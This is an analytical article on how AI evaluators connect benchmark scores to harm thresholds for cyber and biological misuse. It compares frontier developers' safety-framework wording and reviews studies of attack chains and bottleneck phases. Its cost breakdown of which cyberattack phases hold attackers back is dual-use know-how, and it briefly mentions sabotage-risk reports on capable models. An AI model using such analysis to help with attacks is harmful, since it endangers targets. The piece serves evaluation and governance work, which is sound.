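# Mapping benchmark scores to real-world harm thresholds in AI evaluation

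## How steady gains in capability could produce a jump in harm

Mapping benchmark scores to harm thresholds means trying to infer from a model's test results whether it could help someone cause severe harm. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare models. Scores usually rise by some number of points from one model to the next, but the decisions that depend on them are yes-or-no, such as whether a developer adds a safeguard before release.

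Much of the published work concerns cyberattacks and biological weapons. In both fields, evaluators begin with a threat model, a description of who might cause harm, by what route, with what resources and with what result. The route is usually an attack chain, a sequence of steps that must all succeed for the attack to cause harm. Evaluators then try to measure uplift, or how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they already had. Several large developers have also published safety frameworks that set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives as an example the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological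 or nuclear weapons.

People who talk about a model crossing such a threshold may mean different things, and each claim needs different evidence. Some mean that ability jumps, so that one model cannot do a task and its successor does it well. Others mean that ability rises smoothly while the harm it makes possible jumps. Still others mean only that the policy response jumps because a developer or a government has agreed to act at a certain point, which can happen even if ability and harm both rise gradually.

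### Jumps in ability

The idea that ability can jump is studied under the name "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and lists dozens of examples. On one arithmetic test, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, and then scores rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Scores for Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would have expected the larger ones to fail too, which is worrying if the ability is dangerous.

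Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced many of these jumps to the choice of metric. Suppose a model gets each token (a word fragment or digit) right with probability *p*, and an answer earns credit only if all *L* of its tokens are right. The model then scores about *p* to the power *L*. When *L* is large, this score stays near zero until *p* is high and then rises steeply, even if *p* improves smoothly throughout. When they rescored the same GPT-3 outputs by the number of wrong tokens, the jump became a gentle curve. With more test questions, they could detect that even the small models beat chance under the original scoring. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. They did not claim that models cannot have such abilities.

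Later work has found that some gains are abrupt after all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reported that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, rise sharply once a model's prediction error in training falls below a threshold, and that smooth scoring rules do not remove this threshold. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from hundreds of random starting points and found that runs of the same size fell into two clusters, those that had learned the skill and those that had not. The gradual change with size was mostly in the share of runs that succeeded. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined single training runs and found that the probability a model gave to the right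 answer stayed near zero, then jumped between one saved checkpoint and the next. The timing of the jump varied with the random start, but it came earlier, on average, in larger models.

So abrupt learning does occur, although scoring rules produced much of what the early plots showed, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the suddenness as contested. It is less clear how much this matters for dangerous capabilities. Baherwani and colleagues tested models of at most 410 million parameters on tasks such as continuing a repeated pattern. Breaking into a network requires many skills, and if a model learns them abruptly but at different times, its overall progress may well look smooth.

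Evidence from current models suggests modest departures from trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its cyber skills, was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The lead was clear in exploit development (turning a known flaw into a working attack) but uncertain in finding flaws. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, saw no break in the trend after allowing for the model's larger size and the time elapsed, but still thought that cyber capabilities had crossed a threshold. Both views can be right only if consequences can change faster than capabilities.

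### Jumps in harm along an attack chain

The simplest way steady gains in capability could produce a jump in harm is through the multiplication of probabilities. If an attack has five steps that must all succeed, its chance of success is the product of the five steps' probabilities.

| Each of steps 1 to 4 | Step 5 | Average over the steps | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 3% |
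| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 59% |
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.8% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 41% |

In the top three rows, all five steps improve together. Raising them from 0.5 to 0.7 adds about 14 percentage points to the attack's chance of success, and an equal rise from 0.7 to 0.9 adds about 42. In the bottom two rows, only the weakest step changes. Raising it to 0.5 makes the attack fifty times as likely to succeed, while perfecting the other four steps instead would only raise the chance of success from 0.8% to 1%. Such a step is called a bottleneck, and evaluators run separate studies to find it. A benchmark score that averaged all five steps would rise only from 76% to 86% between these two rows. It would also rank the attacker in the fourth row, who succeeds 0.8% of the time, above the one in the second row, who succeeds one time in six.

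This is the same formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to argue that apparent emergence comes from the choice of metric. Researchers choose to give no partial credit on a test, but in an attack the circumstances often impose that rule. A thief who gets through four of five locks gets nothing. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei made the general point in reply to critics, arguing that someone who asks for 15 plus 23 wants 38, and that 37 is no use even though it is close. He allowed that a smooth measure would be very valuable if it could predict the all-or-nothing one, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could.

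The effect is stronger for longer chains of steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calculates the number of steps, *H*, that a model can complete with success rate *s* if it gets each step right with probability *p* and never corrects a mistake. Since *p*^*H* = *s*, *H* = ln *s* / ln *p*. For an even chance of finishing, a model that is right 90% of the time can manage six or seven steps, one that is right 99% of the time can manage about 69, and one that is right 99.9% of the time can manage nearly 700. A gain that looks tiny on a single-step test can therefore determine whether a model finishes a long task.

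Test results show something like this. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compiled scores on The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that the UK's AI Security Institute uses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 11 steps and its successor, Opus 4.6, averaged 16, but neither ever finished the attack. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both averaged 22 steps, and finished in 2 and 6 out of 10 attempts respectively. With so few attempts, the difference between their completion rates is uncertain (the exact 95% confidence interval for 2 in 10 is roughly 3% to 56%). Still, completions went from none to several while the average number of steps rose fairly evenly.

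These effects don't make the curve discontinuous. There are intermediate values between any two rows of the table, and in the bottleneck case the success rate of the whole task rises in direct proportion to that of the weak step, so it jumps only if the weak step's does. But evaluators see only a handful of models released months apart, and at that spacing a steep slope and a true jump look much the same.

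The arithmetic also assumes that attackers follow a fixed chain of steps. As Anterola and colleagues point out, the steps need not be independent, provided that each probability is the chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. But real attackers can switch methods or try again. If either a deceptive email or a software flaw will get them in, their chance of entry is one minus the chance that both fail, so difficulty with one method limits them less. At a 3% success rate, about 22 independent attempts give an even chance of at least one success. When attempts are easy to repeat, the danger can therefore be serious while the success rate per attempt is still low.

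*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) notes that some early steps, such as gathering information about a target, almost never fail, so a modeller may set their success rate at 100%. Any help a model gives at that stage can then be counted only as higher success in later steps. The method also leaves out new kinds of attack that AI makes possible. Figures from Anterola and colleagues show the size of the problem. Multiplying step-by-step estimates for a takeover of a company network gave a success rate of 0.084, while their figure from whole runs of The Last Ones was 0.60 for Mythos Preview. The simulation starts attackers from a set entry route, but removing the entry step from the product raises it only to about 0.14. They left the sevenfold gap as an open question.

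### Jumps from cost and from release

Harm also depends on how many people attack, and that number can jump when the cost of an attack falls. Suppose an attack brings in $10,000 one time in ten. It is profitable on average only if an attempt costs less than $1,000. If the cost falls from $1,100 to $900, everyone facing those figures gains a financial reason to try, even though their chance of success hasn't changed. In practice, costs and gains vary from person to person, which makes the change more gradual, so the size of the jump depends on how many would-be attackers are just short of breaking even. Anterola and colleagues note that if software runs attacks at machine speed, the volume of attacks may come to depend more on what the models can do than on how many criminals there are.

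Epoch AI's review includes an example from cyber defence. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious software flaws publicly disclosed was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just as Mythos Preview reached its first users. This spike could reflect a surge in effort rather than a jump in ability. Anthropic's programme for those users came with up to $100 million in credits, and Epoch AI could not rule out that earlier models would have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on the search.

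Release is the other source, and the most abrupt, since it happens on a particular day and changes nothing about the model. Anterola and colleagues roughly estimate that a model at the level of Mythos Preview would add $0.32 billion a year in harm from cybercrime if only vetted customers could use it, $67.9 billion if anyone could use it through a public interface, and $135.8 billion if anyone could download its weights (the files that make up the model) and strip out its protections. These figures rest on their own illustrative assumptions, and the roughly 200-fold difference between vetted and public access depends mainly on their guess at how well vetting keeps criminals out. Still, it is hard to dispute that wider access increases harm. Epoch AI reached a compatible view without this kind of calculation, concluding that if capabilities like those of Mythos became widely available, defenders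 would probably have to patch flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

### Gradual harm, and the threshold as a convention

It is quite possible that total harm still climbs gradually. In the same calculation, extra harm is about $49.9 billion a year for a model that never completes The Last Ones, $55.9 billion for one that completes it in 2 attempts out of 10, and $67.9 billion at 6 out of 10. Most of the total comes from phishing, fraud and other high-volume crime that does not require taking over a network, so going from no completions to 2 in 10 adds only about 12%. The formula creates part of this smoothness by multiplying harm by the completion rate and keeping the estimates for high-volume crime fixed. Still, the calculation shows that a steep rise in harm from one attack chain can have little effect on the total across many.

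Anterola and colleagues nevertheless propose to draw their lowest line at the first reliable completion. They regard it as a real change in what models can do, since no model before 2026 had managed it. They also argue, on practical grounds, that a yes-or-no boundary is harder to dispute than a figure such as 5%. On the gradual view, that practical reason is the main argument for a threshold. The line is then a convention that commits developers to act at an agreed time, and it need not coincide with any feature of the harm curve.

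The convention matters because safeguards take time to build. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the formal argument that if capability grows faster than the means of controlling it, the gap between them widens even without a sudden leap. It also concedes that the gap may stay small and never become dangerous. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, Fox gives a reason to act before harm is visible. He argues that for years people could dismiss cyber risk from AI by pointing to the lack of real-world damage, which sounded reasonable until a "dangerous threshold effect" made it untenable. When harm rises steeply with capability, the absence of harm so far is weak evidence about what the next model will do.

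A single framework can include both views. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's framework, which labels capabilities "High" if they "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm" and "Critical" if they bring a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new one. "High" fits harm that grows gradually, and "Critical" fits a kind of harm that was not possible before. A threshold can be useful in either case, but setting it one model too late would allow little extra harm if harm rises gradually and possibly a great deal if it rises steeply.

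### Types of assessment

To judge whether a model has reached a threshold, developers commonly use the following types of assessment, in the Frontier Model Forum's classification:

- **Relative capability assessment:** compares a new model's scores with those of an earlier model whose risk the developer has already judged.
- **Bottleneck assessment:** tests whether a model has the specific skill whose absence, in experts' view, holds attackers back.
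- **Threat simulation assessment:** runs large parts of an attack scenario safely from end to end, to measure more directly how far the model would enable it.

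## How safety frameworks word their thresholds

Whichever type of assessment a developer uses, it needs a stated threshold to judge the model against. Developers usually write this threshold in a sentence or two of their safety frameworks, and evaluators must later decide whether a set of test results fits that wording.

### The texts now in force

Developers revise their frameworks often, so any comparison needs dates. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from 15 April 2025. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise the framework. Two weeks later, it still used the existing thresholds to classify its Astra model in *Path to Astra*. A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) released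 it on 28 May 2026 and described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, which replaced the September 2025 version on 17 April 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, the fifth version since February. It took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in early December.

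Crossing a threshold has different consequences at each company. At OpenAI, a model that reaches a "High" threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified them. Google DeepMind requires a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable) before it releases a model at a "Critical Capability Level" to outside users.

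Anthropic has loosened its commitment. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Since rewriting the policy on 24 February 2026, Anthropic has listed its own plans separately from its recommendations for the industry, and it says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

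### Cyber thresholds

OpenAI rates a model High in cyber if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" (hardened systems have strong, up-to-date defences), or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". A model with tools reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find zero-days (software flaws unknown to those who could fix them) of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working attacks. A model also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

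Google DeepMind's single cyber threshold is much shorter. A model crosses it by providing "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The comparison, as defined in a footnote, is with a world without generative AI. The April 2026 revision did not change this wording.

Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, listed the ability to enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyberattacks as a possible serious risk, but Anthropic had not decided on a threshold or safeguards. As Anterola and colleagues point out, version 3.0 dropped the category without deciding on either, and Anthropic still tests for cyber skills without any commitment tied to the results. Version 3.4 does not restore the category.

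### Biological thresholds

All three companies have thresholds for biological weapons, which they group with chemical ones or with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and counts only help beyond what unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 would have given. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the worst class of agents listed by the US Centers for Disease Control. It also reaches Critical if, once connected to equipment, it can complete the whole production of a biological threat without human intervention.

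Google DeepMind's equivalent threshold covers people with low to medium resources. A model crosses it if, in reference scenarios the company has chosen, it gives them uplift that leads to additional expected harm at severe scale. Version 3.1 added a lower "Tracked Capability Level" for attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm".

Anthropic sets separate thresholds for known and new weapons. For known weapons, a model crosses the threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. For new weapons, it crosses the threshold if it lets a team with millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from leading programmes do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.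 The new weapons must be able to cause events at least as bad as COVID-19. Anthropic suggests a possible baseline of a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023.

### Choices behind the wording

| Threshold | Ability or outcome | Baseline | Whom the model helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Ability | None stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Ability | None stated | Model acts largely alone |
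| Google DeepMind, cyber | Outcome | No generative AI | Not stated |
| OpenAI, biology, High | Ability | Tools of 2021 | Novices |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical | Ability | None stated | Experts, or model acts alone |
| Google DeepMind, biology | Outcome | No generative AI | People with low to medium resources |
| Anthropic, known weapons | Ability | None stated | People with basic technical backgrounds |
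| Anthropic, new weapons | Ability | For example, AI models of 2023 | Well-resourced teams |

A threshold defined by an ability is easier to test than one defined by an outcome. Evaluators can build a well-defended network and see whether the model gets through it. To apply an outcome threshold, they must also forecast how many people would use the model for attacks, how well defenders would respond and how much damage would follow. But the outcome is what people care about, and an ability can exist for some time without causing much harm.

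Anterola and colleagues note that the same model can meet OpenAI's High threshold for cyber without meeting Google DeepMind's. For example, a model that can break into reasonably well-defended company networks from start to finish on its own would meet OpenAI's threshold. If defenders could contain most of these intrusions quickly, the additional harm might stay well below a severe scale, and the model would not meet Google DeepMind's threshold. Anthropic's policy has no corresponding threshold.

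The companies' biological thresholds can also classify the same model differently, even where both name an ability. A model that helps a novice make a known agent, but not deploy it, could cross OpenAI's High threshold, which concerns creating the threat. It would not cross Anthropic's, which also requires significant help with deployment.

Google DeepMind's wording is also ambiguous about whether "severe scale" describes the attack itself or the expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If a model adds a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of an attack costing $200 billion, the additional expected harm is $200 million a year. An evaluator who applied the phrase to the attack would conclude that the model had crossed the threshold, but one who applied it to the expected harm might not.

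How much risk a model adds can depend as much on the baseline as on the model. Suppose a group's chance of completing an attack is 2% with the tools of 2021, 5% with the best AI models of 2023 and 8% with a new model. The new model adds six percentage points to the 2021 figure, three to the 2023 figure, and only one if a rival's model already on the market gives the group a 7% chance. OpenAI's cyber thresholds don't name a baseline, and the phrase "existing bottlenecks" could mean those of 2025, when OpenAI wrote it, or those that remain when evaluators test the model.

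Thresholds for novices and experts address different routes to harm. A novice threshold covers an ability that some people already have and many more might gain, while an expert threshold covers attacks that very few people, or none, can carry out today. A model might cross either one without the other, because explaining known methods could greatly help a beginner without helping a specialist. Small changes in wording can also change whom a threshold covers. OpenAI's legal framework repeats most of its High cyber threshold but requires the model to provide substantial uplift "to small organizations", a condition that the Preparedness Framework lacks.

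Some companies consider marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond that of models already available. Google DeepMind doesn't consider rival models when judging whether its own model has crossed a threshold, because its framework's baseline is a world without generative AI. It does consider them when deciding whether to release the model. If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the company reasons, its own release probably adds little risk. Anthropic also allows arguments of this kind, but if one plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the risk report. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal risk is small.

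It is reasonable to consider marginal risk, since withholding a model does little good if people can get the same help elsewhere. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry's standards weaken over time. If ten successive releases each add one percentage point to attackers' chance of success, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, even though that chance has risen by ten points.

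### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold is a stated level of expected harm that a developer or regulator considers unacceptable. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give the example of a rule that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Capabilities matter to a safety framework only because of the harm they might lead to, and Koessler et al. consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because risk thresholds directly specify how much risk is too much.

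They nevertheless advise against relying on risk thresholds alone, because estimates of risk from AI are still too unreliable. They recommend that developers set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. If risk estimates become more reliable, they think risk thresholds should arguably play a more direct part. They also regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable. Anterola and colleagues, who propose common thresholds for the industry, similarly use estimates of expected harm to help place capability thresholds but not to decide on releases.

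None of the three companies quite follows this advice. Google DeepMind words its misuse thresholds in terms of expected harm but gives no figure, so its evaluators have the difficult task of estimating risk but no numerical limit to compare their estimate with. OpenAI gives figures for the severity of harm but does not say what probability of such harm it would accept, so evaluators cannot calculate how capable a model would have to be to exceed the acceptable risk.

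### Definitions of harm in law

Every threshold depends on how much harm counts. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in what it calls its plain meaning, gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and addresses legal definitions in separate documents.

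Legal definitions in the United States set a much lower threshold. According to Anterola and colleagues, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define a catastrophic risk as a risk of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 counts property damage from a single incident, so many small frauds would not qualify, however much they cost in total. Yet high-volume crime of that sort accounts for most of the extra harm in Anterola and colleagues' estimates.

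European law contains no comparable figures. The EU AI Act defines systemic risk by a significant impact on the EU market, through either a model's reach or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers can show compliance by signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which lets them define their own risk tiers. These tiers must be measurable and must refer at least to a model's capabilities.

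These laws define harm but leave each developer to set the capability threshold at which it must act. In California, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. This gives developers a reason to word their frameworks vaguely, since vague commitments are harder to break.

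OpenAI's two frameworks suggest that capability thresholds can be only weakly linked to harm figures. Its Frontier Governance Framework follows the law and defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. That financial figure is less than a hundredth of the one in the Preparedness Framework. Yet the upper two of the Governance Framework's three tiers for cyber and for biology largely repeat the wording of the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds. If OpenAI had derived its thresholds from the amount of harm it wanted to prevent, the lower figure would probably have led to lower thresholds. OpenAI says the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, which explains why the figures differ but not why the thresholds are worded so similarly.

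### Missing numbers and undefined words

In December 2025, SaferAI published the most detailed rating of these frameworks, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not adopting practices that others already use.

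Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept. The raters wanted a probability and a severity, but often found words such as "severe" and "acceptable" with no measurable conditions. They argued that if a tolerance is explicit, outsiders can judge whether it is reasonable and notice if it is later weakened. The scores cover the frameworks of 2025, before the latest Anthropic and Google DeepMind versions. They measure written commitments, which may differ from what companies do.

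The developers' own documents give reasons not to use fixed numbers. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in advance, in great detail, which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It asks developers to make a strong argument for safety instead, and admits that they may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Google DeepMind expects its assessments to involve some subjective analysis while the science is still developing. OpenAI describes its determinations as a holistic judgement based on all the available evidence.

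This is a good reply to anyone who wants a framework to set a threshold score on a particular benchmark, because a benchmark can become too easy for new models within months. It is a weaker reply to the SaferAI raters, because a company can state how likely a disaster of a given size would have to be before it withheld a model, and still leave open how it will estimate that likelihood.

Besides lacking numbers, the thresholds use undefined words, so two evaluators could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber requires working attacks on "many" hardened critical systems. If a model succeeds against three of the five systems that evaluators try, they could defend either answer. "Meaningful" assistance to novices is also undefined. A trial might find that people with a model complete 10% more of a task,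 but the threshold gives no way to decide whether that is enough. OpenAI calls its cyber tiers "measurable thresholds" in the legal framework, but they contain the same undefined words.

In practice, these words get much of their meaning from the tests a developer chooses. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the 2025 text says almost nothing about the evaluations, so readers have to look for them in the reports OpenAI publishes with each model. The post's author was moderately worried about the thresholds, especially the one for cyber.

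Adding another level does not help if its wording is equally vague. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a GovAI staff member welcomes the lower Tracked Capability Level because it prompts the company to act earlier. But they point out that in biology the new level differs from the critical one only in referring to "significant" rather than "severe" harm, and that Google DeepMind does not explain what the difference means in practice.

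### Lines that move and categories that disappear

A developer may have good reason to reword a threshold, such as a better understanding of the threat. But it has the most reason to examine the wording when a model is about to cross the threshold, which is also when a change is hardest to trust.

Anthropic's thresholds for automated AI research are the clearest example. From March 2025, it had separate thresholds for fully automating entry-level AI research work and for dramatically speeding up AI progress (Anthropic, 2026). On 10 February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the entry-level threshold, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, it issued version 3.0 of its framework. Under the current version, the threshold is met if a model can replace all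 of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automated research. The entry-level threshold is gone, although Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier ones.

The timing does not prove that the approaching model caused the change. Anthropic says it made the change because one company cannot keep the overall risk low if its competitors carry on without strong protections. It had also already promised reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models, so that it would not have to rely on the subjective judgement alone. Still, a model that automated entry-level research and nothing more would have crossed a threshold in January 2026 and would not cross one now.

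Anthropic has changed its biological thresholds too. In May 2026 it revised the threshold for new weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the change. Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy with most new versions of the policy, so readers can compare the wording. The SaferAI raters found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and that outsiders cannot easily tell a weakened commitment from a sensible correction without such records.

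OpenAI's planned rewrite of its safety rules also comes as a model reaches a threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the rewrite to models approaching or reaching the critical levels in the existing rules. In this case, though, OpenAI applied the old wording to Astra before replacing it.

Revisions can also tighten a framework. Google DeepMind (2025) said that it had sharpened its definitions in September 2025 to identify the threats that need the strictest controls, and in 2026 it added a lower level that extended the framework to less severe harm. Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn that a model may soon reach a critical level. The company can move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, provided that it judges the risks acceptable and the critical level still distant. That may be sensible if the warning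 came too early, but the safety margin then depends on the company's own judgement of how close the model is to the critical level.

Some frameworks set no threshold for certain risks. OpenAI now treats nuclear and radiological risk as a research category, which it studies without setting High or Critical thresholds, and it does the same for two parts of what it used to call "model autonomy". Anthropic has no cyber threshold, even though it restricted access to Mythos Preview because of that model's cyber skills. Since version 3.1 of its policy, the company has stated more clearly that it may pause development whenever it thinks fit. But outsiders have no published cyber threshold they can use to check whether it treats the next model the same way.

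## Finding the step that holds attackers back

OpenAI's High threshold for cyber refers to "existing bottlenecks", so evaluators must identify those bottlenecks before they can apply it. They do this through bottleneck analysis, in which they list representative attacks, split each one into steps, judge which steps require the most time, money or skill, and test models on those steps. They focus on these steps because helping attackers with an already easy step changes little.

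Evaluators usually split attacks into steps using frameworks from cyber defence. The Cyber Kill Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, divides an attack into seven phases. MITRE ATT&CK catalogues attackers' methods in real incidents in far more detail. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises developers to also state their assumptions, including the tools, skills and resources an attack requires and how capable the attackers are, from novices to the most advanced groups.

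### Google DeepMind's attack-chain study

Google DeepMind published a detailed example of the method in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started from more than 12,000 recorded cases of people using or trying to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had collected from over 20 countries. The uses ranged from reading up on known software flaws to making fraudulent business emails more persuasive.

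They also drew on records of past breaches to choose seven typical attack chains: phishing, malware, denial of service (flooding a service with traffic until it fails), man-in-the-middle attacks (secretly intercepting communications), SQL injection (inserting commands into a website's database queries), zero-day attacks, and cross-site scripting (planting malicious code in a web page). They favoured attacks that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI.

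They argue that advanced attacks have been rare partly because some phases take months of expert work, so AI would matter most where it greatly reduced that work. They compare their set of attacks to the basket of goods that statisticians price to measure inflation. If evaluators keep estimating how much work the same attacks take as models improve, they should see when attacking becomes easier.

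To find the expensive phases, Rodriguez and colleagues first reviewed breach investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant. They then asked ten offensive security experts at Google about thirteen damaging attacks since 2010, including the Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme and the WannaCry ransomware outbreak. For each phase of an attack, the experts estimated the days of work and the money that a median-skilled Google security expert would need to repeat it without AI. The researchers priced the labour at a salary of $500,000 and called any phase that made up at least 10% of the total cost a bottleneck.

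| Phase | What the attacker does | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | Prepares malicious software or other tools | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | Researches the target | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | Steals data or does damage | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to break in | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | Gets the tools to the target | 4 | 8% |
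| Command and control | Directs the hijacked machines remotely | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | Secures lasting access | 2 | 3% |

The ranking of the top two phases is plausible, but the numbers are rough. Only one expert made the initial estimates for six of the thirteen attacks, although a second reviewed them. A single attack, the 2020 compromise of the software company SolarWinds, raised the average cost of actions on objectives from $16,500 to $525,000. The 10% rule is also lenient, because if all seven phases cost the same, each would make up 14% of the total and count as a bottleneck.

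A deeper problem is that all thirteen attacks are known because the attackers got in, so the survey can show what resources successful attacks took but not which step stopped the attackers who failed. A step can take few resources to attempt and still fail nearly every time.

Rodriguez and colleagues then tested a model on the skills the bottlenecks require. They obtained 50 challenges from Pattern Labs, a company that had kept them private, so the model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. In each challenge, the model had to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, by breaking into a system or solving a similar problem. It had 30 turns, with one command per turn.

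The results are now out of date. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. It often mistyped commands, fell back on generic strategies or got stuck trying small variations of a failed idea. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that it could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that AI at the time mainly helped them work faster and on a larger scale.

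The model solved 40% of the challenges in staying hidden, 30% in developing malware, 11% in gathering information and 6% in exploiting flaws. These percentages are consistent with 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16, so the model probably solved just one challenge in each of the last two categories.

Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) stressed in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, their summary of the study, that existing tests often overlooked evasion and long-term access, where AI could be particularly effective. Their cost survey gives a reason for caution about this emphasis, because Rodriguez and colleagues associate these skills mainly with installation and command and control, the two phases that the experts priced lowest. A model could therefore become very good at hiding without making most attacks much cheaper, although it might still make them more likely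 to succeed.

### What Google has done with the method since

By November 2025, Google was using the method to decide whether a model had reached its critical level for cyber. According to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company had one or two experts review each past attack and estimate the cost of every phase. Google also estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate.

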